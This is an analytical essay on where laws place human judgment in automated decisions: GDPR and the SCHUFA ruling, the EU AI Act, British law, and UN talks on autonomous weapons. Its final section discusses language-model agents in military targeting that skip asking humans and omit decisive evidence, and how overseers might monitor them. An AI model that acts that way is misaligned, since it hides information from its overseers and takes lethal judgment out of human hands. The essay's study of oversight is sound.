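Section 35a's strict rule applies only to full automation. German law does little to stop an authority from having software recommend how to use its discretion and an official sign the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may then stop exercising the discretion the law gives them. A court can overturn a decision if the official never used her discretion, but a claimant will struggle to prove this when the file contains a signature. Section 35a therefore gives the least protection in the cases that most need judgment, because it requires an official to be involved without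 ensuring that she weighs anything.

Germany's tax and social-welfare codes have a looser test, which allows automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A tax return can reach an official if the authority's risk software flags it, if staff pick it at random, or if the taxpayer uses a special section of the form to ask for a person. The criteria for flagging are secret, presumably so that taxpayers can't arrange their returns to avoid them.

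The section of the form matters most for unforeseen cases, which the risk software may not flag. A German welfare office must likewise consider relevant facts that its software would miss, but the social code doesn't specify how a claimant should alert an official to them. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 drops the restrictions in section 35a and instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and offer non-digital advice and hearings.

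### SCHUFA and the word "solely"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as public authorities. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision may still be fully automated if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

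The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

SCHUFA is a German company that sells banks and other clients a score estimating how likely a person is to pay her debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to do business with. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to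 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the CJEU.

For Article 22 to apply, there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU reasoned as follows:

1. The regulation doesn't define "decision", but its wording is broad enough to cover the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
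2. SCHUFA produces the score automatically, so the score rests solely on automated processing.
3. According to the court in Wiesbaden, banks refuse a loan in almost every case where the score is too low, so the score significantly affects the applicant.
4. Therefore, where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court identified the scoring, which came before the bank's own decision, as the relevant decision, so it didn't need to find that the bank's decision was solely automated. A human acting later at the bank could not by itself take the scoring outside the rule.

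The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score. The bank might have to explain it but usually couldn't, because it wouldn't know the logic. Each company could then direct the applicant to the other. Treating the score as a decision means that SCHUFA has to explain it.

The ruling described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. It didn't ban credit scores, but left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German statute authorised the scoring. That court doubted that it did, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their production.

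### How strongly is "strongly"?

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's account of how lenders use scores. The CJEU therefore didn't have to say how much reliance on a score is too much, or how to measure it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a commentator's objection that the ruling replaces a clear criterion, whether any human took part, with an uncertain one that may be hard to prove.

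The objection is right about the uncertainty, but an organization could have met the clear criterion by including a person who did nothing. The harder problem is finding evidence of reliance, since frequent agreement doesn't prove it. A bank that refuses 95% of applicants with low scores may be following the score, or its staff may be reading the files and finding that most of these applicants can't afford the loan. The radiologists at Northwell nearly always agreed with their software, although they read the scans themselves.

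An auditor could separate the two explanations by showing staff copies of the same files with different scores. If nothing else in the files changes, the influence of the score is

$$I = P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{low score shown}) - P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{high score shown})$$

| | Refused with a low score shown | Refused with a high score shown | Influence of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
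| Second bank | 95% | 20% | 0.75 |

Both banks refuse the same share of low scorers. At the first, staff would have refused nearly all of them anyway, while at the second the score determined the outcome in three-quarters of the cases. The CJEU didn't prescribe this test, and a bank could reasonably dispute where between 0.05 and 0.75 "strongly" begins. But unlike an agreement rate, the test measures how much the decision depends on the score, which is what the ruling is about.

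The ruling's effect on a welfare office that calculates its own scores is less clear. The gap in the duty to explain arose because one company had the information and another took the final step, whereas the office has the information and takes the final step itself. A claimant would probably have to argue either that the office's score is itself a decision or that a caseworker who always follows it adds nothing, so the refusal is solely automated. The CJEU's concern that organisations might evade Article 22 supports her, but the court ruled only on credit agencies whose scores go to someone else.

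### Meaningful involvement in British law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement in taking it. A decision would therefore still count as solely automated if an employee approved every score without thinking. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

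The phrase "in taking it" also limits who counts to people who contribute to the individual decision, which avoids the problem Huq raises, that every system has human designers. The definition doesn't require that person to act last, so a caseworker whose interview notes change the outcome might count even if software issues the refusal.

The Act is stricter about what counts as human involvement but allows more decisions to be made without it. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas Britain now generally permits them, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Most British claimants can therefore expect a person to be involved only after the software has decided. The Act also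 lets the government specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, which could make the test clearer or weaken it.

### Overseers while the system runs

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The Act lists systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or a person's creditworthiness as high-risk.

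Article 14 therefore involves people at two stages. Engineers have to consider the overseer when they design the system, and the overseer has to be able to intervene when it runs, though she doesn't have to approve each output. Someone who watched a benefits system's refusals, looked into odd ones and could switch the system off might satisfy the article without having seen the shift worker's claim. Overseers are also meant to stay aware of automation bias, which experience and training don't reliably prevent.

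A much stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in policing, migration and border control where the law considers this disproportionate. Here the law does fix the stage for human judgment, just before anyone acts on the match. This seems sensible for a decision that is easy to state and can lead to someone's detention within minutes.

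None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of how Article 14 works in practice.

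### Contesting the result

A right to contest places a person after the decision, but it is of little use to someone who can't find out how the decision was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

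Such an explanation could help the shift worker. If the office told her that the program would have accepted her claim with a different monthly income, she might realise that she had averaged her wages over the wrong months. The man with his sister's children would learn less, because the program has no input for them. The right to an explanation helps him mainly by showing him what nobody considered, but he needs a person who can consider a new reason.

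### Why adding a person isn't enough

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, writes that people can exercise judgment in design, real-time monitoring and audits after the decision. It also warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve outcomes and can serve to deflect blame. The document doesn't interpret the law, so it can't establish what Article 22 or Article 14 requires, but it helps readers judge whether those requirements could work.

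One of its examples is a Polish system that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The system would have passed a legal test based only on whether advisers had the power to intervene.

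The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They did not follow the fair recommendations more often than the unfair ones, and they put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence and authority, but that wouldn't solve this problem, because these people could intervene but had other priorities.

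The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential form, because the overseer can still act before the output takes effect. This matters most when harm is irreversible. But stopping one bad refusal doesn't change how the system decides later cases, and the EDPS accepts that oversight can't make up for a defective system.

Later audits have the opposite weakness. An office might review a random 2% of its refusals and correct its program when it finds a pattern. That would protect future claimants, but 98% of the people it had already wrongly refused would not have had their cases reviewed. If only one refusal in a thousand resembles that of the man with the children, a sample of 200 out of 10,000 refusals would miss all ten such cases about 82% of the time.

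Airports check whether screeners are paying attention by using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and tells the screeners which ones they missed. A regulator could test a supervisor in the same way by planting mistaken refusals among those she reviews, provided that nobody sent the planted refusal letters. This would give better evidence of meaningful involvement than counting her signatures, and it would show whether she rejects sound refusals.

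### Does any law fix the stage?

Austrian law comes closest to supporting the claim that human judgment belongs at a fixed stage. According to a ministry draft of March 2026, published by the Austrian Parliament, the general law on administrative procedure requires a human to approve an authority's decisions. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, this requirement places a person at one point in each case. The draft would allow full automation, and the government later introduced a bill for the same purpose.

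The rules described so far differ both in where they require a person and in whether a case can end without one considering it.

| Rule | Where the law requires a person | Can a case end without a person considering it? |
|---|---|---|
| Italian rulings of 2019 | In designing the tool, and wherever she can reject its results | Yes |
| German section 35a | In authorising automation by law, and in any decision with discretion or a margin of judgment | Yes, if there is neither |
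| GDPR Article 22 | In the decision, unless an exception applies | Yes, under an exception, if nobody asks for a person |
| British Act of 2025 | For most decisions, after the decision, on request | Yes, if nobody asks |
| AI Act Article 14 | In oversight while the system is in use | Yes, except for most biometric matches |
| Current Austrian procedure | In approving the decision | No, if approval involves reading the file |

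A law can fix a stage for one class of decisions without supporting the fixed-stage claim. If $C$ is the class that a statute covers, the statute requires

$$\forall d \in C\;\; J(d,s)$$

for its chosen stage $s$. The fixed-stage claim needs the same $s$ for every class. Even the EU's own rules don't meet that condition, since they require confirmation before anyone acts on a biometric match but let a bank with a customer's consent wait until she asks for a person. Lawmakers could be wrong to vary the stage, and some of them vary it to save money. But anyone who claims that human judgment must always come just before the outcome has to reject most of these laws and can't cite them as support.

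The claim that human judgment is necessary fits these laws better. Wherever they let software settle a case alone, they either rely on people to have judged in advance or allow a person to judge later. The Austrian bill would move some of that judgment to an earlier stage. Its impact assessment, *Vorblatt und WFA*, explains that nobody can properly assess the data-protection risks until someone has determined which matters authorities may automate, because the relevant data differ from one field of law to another. If officials no longer have to approve each decision in those fields, whoever selects the matters to automate will have to judge which kinds of case don't need an official's approval.

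## Where do states place human judgment in the use of force?

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so its rules on human oversight don't cover weapons. Armed forces must instead follow international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, avoid attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. None of these rules specifies a stage at which a person has to exercise judgment.

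For more than a decade, governments have discussed in Geneva whether autonomous weapons call for a rule requiring human judgment. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that a person activates such a weapon, which then selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike. The person may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense.

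### From a commander's aims to a strike

Armies usually choose targets in several steps. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a process in which staff narrow a pool of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria, and a commander then approves some of them. NATO divides planned targeting into six phases and uses a faster procedure for targets that turn up during an operation.

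Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy guns in a valley from shelling a town. She has a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it.

| Stage | What people may have to judge | What machines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Whether stopping the guns is worth the danger to soldiers and civilians | Little |
| Intelligence | Which reports about the guns to believe | Combine radar tracks, images and intercepted messages |
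| Target selection | Which guns matter most and which weapon suits them | Rank the candidates |
| Legal assessment | Whether the guns are lawful targets and whether the likely civilian harm is excessive | Estimate the damage from a blast |
| Activation | Whether to launch now, over what area and for how long | Refuse to operate outside those limits |
| Engagement | Whether to strike this particular object | Match the object to a stored profile and strike it |
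| Review | Whether the strike worked and whom it harmed | Compare images from before and after |

An autonomous munition takes over the engagement, but people have usually done much of the work in the earlier rows. In *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli treat human judgment as spread across strategic, operational and tactical levels, so that no single operator exercises all of it.

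In ordinary air strikes, several people already share the judgment. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the building it hits. Analysts have found the building, a lawyer has checked it and a commander has approved it, so a rule that counted only the pilot's judgment would leave out most of the judgment in the strike.

### Who picked the target?

It is harder to say who selects the target when a munition searches for guns by itself. Sari notes that "target selection" has no settled meaning. If the term includes the commander's choice of a category, such as enemy guns of a certain type, people and machines select targets together, but if it means only finding a particular gun, the machine selects the target alone. States could therefore agree that a person must be involved in selecting targets and still disagree about when that person has to act.

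The group of governmental experts that ran the Geneva talks spent part of its last session on this problem. It wanted its definition to exclude any weapon whose target people had already chosen. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 1 September, shows that the delegates were far from agreeing on what such a choice involves. Norway gave as examples a vehicle with a certain number plate and a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, but thought that people should also have settled the circumstances of the attack. Israel disagreed, arguing that people have made the critical judgment once they have determined the target. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the circumstances of a future attack, since the weather may change or the enemy may do something unexpected, and suggested that people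 should take the anticipated circumstances into account. China objected that armies have used weapons set off by the victim since the First World War, and that the operators of these weapons never know the moment of engagement.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September how he reads the phrase "specific group of targets". People choose such a group when they determine the grouping themselves, for example by identifying a certain formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. On this reading, the classification depends on whether the commander's judgment was about a particular object, not on how long before the strike she made it. A missile sent against one known gun therefore falls outside the definition even if it flies for an hour, while the commander's munition falls inside it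 even if it finds a gun within a minute.

### Judgment and control that suit the context

The experts' eleven guiding principles of 2019 do not specify the stage at which people should exercise judgment. One of them allows people and machines to interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, provided that the weapon's use complies with the law.

Later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such judgement and control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states in 2025 what the phrase implied about timing, including whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target.

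The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), no longer contained that prohibition. It stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" for compliance with international law, and asked states to ensure it across a weapon's whole life cycle. It didn't define the phrase but listed measures that states should take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
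- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a human, including by learning as it operates
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

A commander could take most of these measures before launch. She could limit the munition to the valley, thirty minutes of searching and one strike, and set it to destroy itself if it finds no target. The draft therefore didn't require anyone to approve the strike itself, but somebody had to be able to anticipate and control its effects, which is harder in a valley full of farms than on the open sea.

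### "Appropriate levels" of judgment

The United States has long opposed a fixed standard. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal review. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, so commanders and operators need not approve each strike to exercise an appropriate level of judgment.

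In a 2018 working paper, the United States explained why it preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator who approves a weapon's recommendations by reflex controls it but exercises hardly any judgment. But automation can help carry out a commander's intentions, for instance by guiding a weapon more accurately to the target she chose.

In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on a site run by the US military academy at West Point. The article identifies three recurring American arguments: that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would put armies at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, and that people remain accountable whatever the machine does. The right amount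 of judgment also varies, and a system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input at the time of use than a loitering munition in a crowded city.

This last point is a good argument against requiring a person at the same stage for every weapon. A sailor has no time to approve each shot at a missile that will hit her ship in seconds. But a person's decision could still come too early in the case of the munition in the city. A treaty could set a different minimum for each kind of target and place, as the EU does for biometric identification when it requires two people to confirm a match. The word "appropriate" leaves every such minimum to the state using the weapon. The argument about enemies who ignore the rules is more serious, because it depends on who joins a treaty and whether others can detect cheating. Cheating is difficult to detect when the forbidden feature is software.

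The Lieber Institute article is sympathetic to American flexibility but gives an example of how it can fail. During the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system reportedly generated tens of thousands of human targets, and officers spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. At that speed, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes at the system's reported error rate of 10%. The Israeli military has denied that it worked this way and says that analysts had to examine each target independently. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people ordered the strikes, but if the reports are right, those people exercised very little judgment at that last stage.

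### Firmer limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a serious risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would allow autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

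The second restriction is about how long a judgment stays true. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. It may be a lawful target while they are aboard and a protected object an hour later. Suppose someone correctly judges an object to be a lawful target, and objects of that kind lose this status at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that her judgment still holds after $t$ hours is

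$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

With invented rates of 0.1 for buses carrying soldiers and 0.001 for tanks, the results are as follows.

| Time since the judgment | Bus still a lawful target | Tank still a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 99.9% |
| 6 hours | 55% | 99.4% |

A commander can therefore make an early judgment safer by shortening the mission or by choosing targets whose status rarely changes. The ICRC's restriction takes the second approach. It rules out targets for which an earlier judgment is likely to be out of date, though it doesn't require a person to make a judgment at the moment of engagement. It helps less when a tank's crew climbs out to surrender, because the tank itself looks the same.

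Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be properly accountable without meaningful control, and that users must understand how a system works to have that control. This responds to the American claim that people remain accountable whatever the machine does. A law can hold a commander accountable for a strike she could not have predicted, but punishing her may be unfair, which is the responsibility gap again.

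"Meaningful human control" doesn't by itself specify the stage at which people must exercise judgment either. Campaigners and the ICRC differ from the United States mainly in wanting outside limits on what a state may count as enough human control. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is such a limit, because it would apply however carefully a state planned their use.

### From the draft to the September report

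By July 2026, paragraph 36 of the experts' draft report contained the requirement for human judgement and control, along with four measures. The ICRC urged states to keep this detail. It also wanted to keep a paragraph requiring these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, records the chair's summary of what states had agreed. The report still requires human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and sets out measures for doing so. It also includes steps to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life.

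Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that followed the talks, called the result significantly watered down. By its account, Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version dropped:

- references to design and development
- the reference to ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
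- compliance with international law as a whole, leaving only humanitarian law.

Two of these cuts affect where people must judge. The December draft asked states to take its prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing a weapon as well as when using it. Without that request, the text puts less pressure on engineers and buyers, who make some of the earliest judgments about what a weapon can recognise. Dropping predictability and reliability weakens early judgment in particular, because a commander who judges before launch depends on the weapon behaving as she expects. The chair's summary does mention a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects, which may partly make up for this.

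Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and that states shouldn't read them as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its forms and methods. Austria regretted the deletions and last-minute changes, and wanted humans to always remain in control.

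Turkey's reading rules out only a requirement for constant direct control at every phase, which hardly anyone in the talks was demanding and which the December draft didn't include either. It leaves open how much control the text does require at a given point, such as the moment of engagement. That question had to stay open for Turkey, Russia and Austria all to join the consensus.

The convention's members took up the report at their Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most of the countries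 there supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a resolution from the previous month in which 163 states called for negotiations.

### Can an officer verify a target at launch?

Some of the law may already limit how early people can finish judging. An officer who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC considers it binding on all states as customary law. Sari argues from this duty as follows:

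1. The duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, not a category.
2. When a weapon searches for members of a category, nobody knows at activation which object it will attack.
3. Therefore nobody can complete the verification at activation.

He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and establishing which object is the target (individuation). Before launching her munition, the commander can collect reports about the guns and determine that guns of this type are lawful targets, but she can't yet establish which object the munition will strike. If she had fired a missile at one known gun, she could have done all four beforehand.

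Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* supports the first step of the argument with national practice. Norway's military manual requires a planned attack to locate "the right person", and the American manual requires confirmation that the object under attack is the intended one. The argument also affects proportionality, because an officer can't weigh civilian harm against the military value of a target she hasn't finished verifying.

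As Sari reads it, the ICRC wants the operator to fulfil the whole duty before launch. If Sari is right that the operator can't, that position would make it unlawful to use any weapon that searches for members of a category. This is stricter than what the ICRC itself asks for, since the ICRC would permit such weapons against tanks and warships.

A state that wants to use the munition could reply that the commander doesn't need to know which object it will hit. Let $V$ be the set of objects in the valley that the munition might attack, and let $M(x)$ mean that $x$ is a military objective. If she has verified that

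$$\forall x \in V\;\; M(x)$$

then whatever the munition strikes will be a military objective. This is a good reply where nothing else can enter $V$. The Phalanx gun, which navies have used since 1980, finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself, and few civilian objects fly at a warship like a missile. In the valley, however, $V$ changes whenever a farmer drives his tractor out of a barn. The commander's general judgment was true at launch and may be false twenty minutes later.

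The article that sets out the duty to verify also requires the commander to take feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. If a weapon with a video link was available, she may have breached the law by choosing a munition that cuts off contact. The state might also reply that the duty to verify covers only what is feasible, and that nobody can feasibly verify anything once the munition is out of contact, but that reply does not address her choice of munition.

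Sari holds that the duty to verify remains unfinished at launch, then considers how operators and machines can divide its parts. This doesn't show that a *person* must complete the verification. The law places duties on people, but people use instruments to fulfil them, as a gunner relies on radar. Perhaps the munition's sensors can establish on her behalf which object is a gun.

Whether a commander can judge a strike before launch depends on the place as well as the weapon. Suppose a munition's sensors recognise 95% of guns and mistake 5% of tractors for guns. In a valley with 10 guns and 40 tractors, it would flag 9.5 guns and 2 tractors on average, so about 17% of the flagged objects would be tractors. In a valley with 10 guns and 400 tractors, it would flag 20 tractors on average, and about 68% of the flagged objects would be tractors. Even if tests had measured both error rates perfectly,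 the commander would still have to find out the mix of guns and tractors in the valley before launch, or keep someone watching who could stop the strike.

According to this argument, early human judgment isn't enough on its own. A state would also have to either have a person confirm the object or show that the sensors are reliable enough for that area at that time. Some states would also dispute the argument's starting point. Turkey, for example, isn't a party to the protocol, and its delegate denied that accepting the text meant accepting these duties as customary law.

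### How far from the strike can judgment be?

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who worries about judgment that is too remote, is concerned with an earlier stage. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), she accepts that humans needn't decide at every step from finding a target to striking it. But she says human judgment must at least be part of the ordinary explanation of why an outcome happened. Otherwise, she argues, it can't serve the purposes people want it for: safety, responsibility, dignity and stable institutions.

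Her example is data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture. Older software follows rules that people set in advance. An agent built on a language model can take a plain-language instruction, such as to find which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, and plan its own search. It might detect a little blue, like the hostage's clothes, in footage from three cameras and estimate each truck's probability of carrying the hostage.

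Davidovic thinks that four abilities make such agents useful and also displace human judgment:

- **Initiative.** The agent decides when to ask a person. It might remember that tree shade once changed a vehicle's colour, and carry on at a lower level of confidence without asking.
- **Interpretation.** It decides what the evidence means, for instance that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph come from the same vehicle.
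- **Pursuit of goals.** It breaks an order into smaller tasks and reorders them as things change, so it reworks what the commander intended.
- **Memory.** Past observations change how it reads new ones, so it may treat two situations differently that look the same to an observer.

She acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice, a system from the defence company Anduril that combines such data, relies on language-model agents. But an American military strategy of January 2026 includes plans to use AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to executing the kill chain.

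Davidovic argues that an agent's selection of information can cause a mistake even when a commander reviews the result and decides whether to strike. The commander is like a prosecutor who hears from a police officer that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but isn't told about a video that proves the suspect's alibi. If the prosecutor charges the innocent man, we would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, not by the prosecutor's signature.

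The example is persuasive about the prosecutor, but commanders relied on other people's summaries long before there were agents. An intelligence officer who leaves out a report about children in a building has the same effect. Davidovic can reply that the officer's judgment, though bad, is still a human judgment that explains the strike, and that someone can question the officer about it. With an agent, there may be no human judgment behind the most important selection.

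What explains a strike also depends on the question being asked. The commander's order explains why the army attacked any truck at all that night, which may satisfy someone who wants to know whether civilians control the war. But the family of a driver killed by mistake want to know why the army attacked that truck and not the one behind it, and the explanation may be the agent's reading of a patch of blue. Davidovic's minimum therefore needs to specify which outcome human judgment must explain. For target verification, that outcome is the choice of the particular truck.

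Another objection is that people already exercised judgment when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic thinks that if the agent keeps revising its plan, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's will explain a particular strike. She is probably right about an agent with no fixed limits. This is less clear if ordinary code, which the model can't reinterpret, prevents the agent from recommending a strike unless two independent sensors agree. If that rule blocks a strike, the judgment of the people who wrote it explains why. Davidovic herself recommends including parts that a language model doesn't interpret, which suggests that the distance between human judgment and a particular strike depends partly on how people build the agent.

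She also doubts that a human could oversee such an agent in real time, because it processes too much too quickly. The overseer would need help from another AI, and would then be judging whether the agents seemed to work properly rather than whether the truck was a lawful target. But a person can check what matters most without checking everything. The system could show the overseer the strongest evidence against striking each proposed target, along with the original images. This would have helped the prosecutor if the software had recognised the alibi as important. Since the agent might discard the one report that matters, an army would have to test it by planting such reports and counting how many reached the commander.

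Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She recommends better testing and limits on how far human judgment may be from an outcome, based on the purpose that judgment is meant to serve. She also warns against relying on human judgment as the main safeguard where it can't have any effect, because a nominal sign-off distracts from measures that might work.

The Geneva text may not cover the agents she describes, because it applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. An agent that only fuses data seems to fall outside it if a commander must approve every strike. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Sari on the adopted definition, points out that its wording is loose enough to include a network of sensors and software "operating together" with a weapon. States might then have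 to review the fusion software too. If the definition is read more narrowly, an army could avoid the text's requirements by adding a commander who approves whatever the agent presents.
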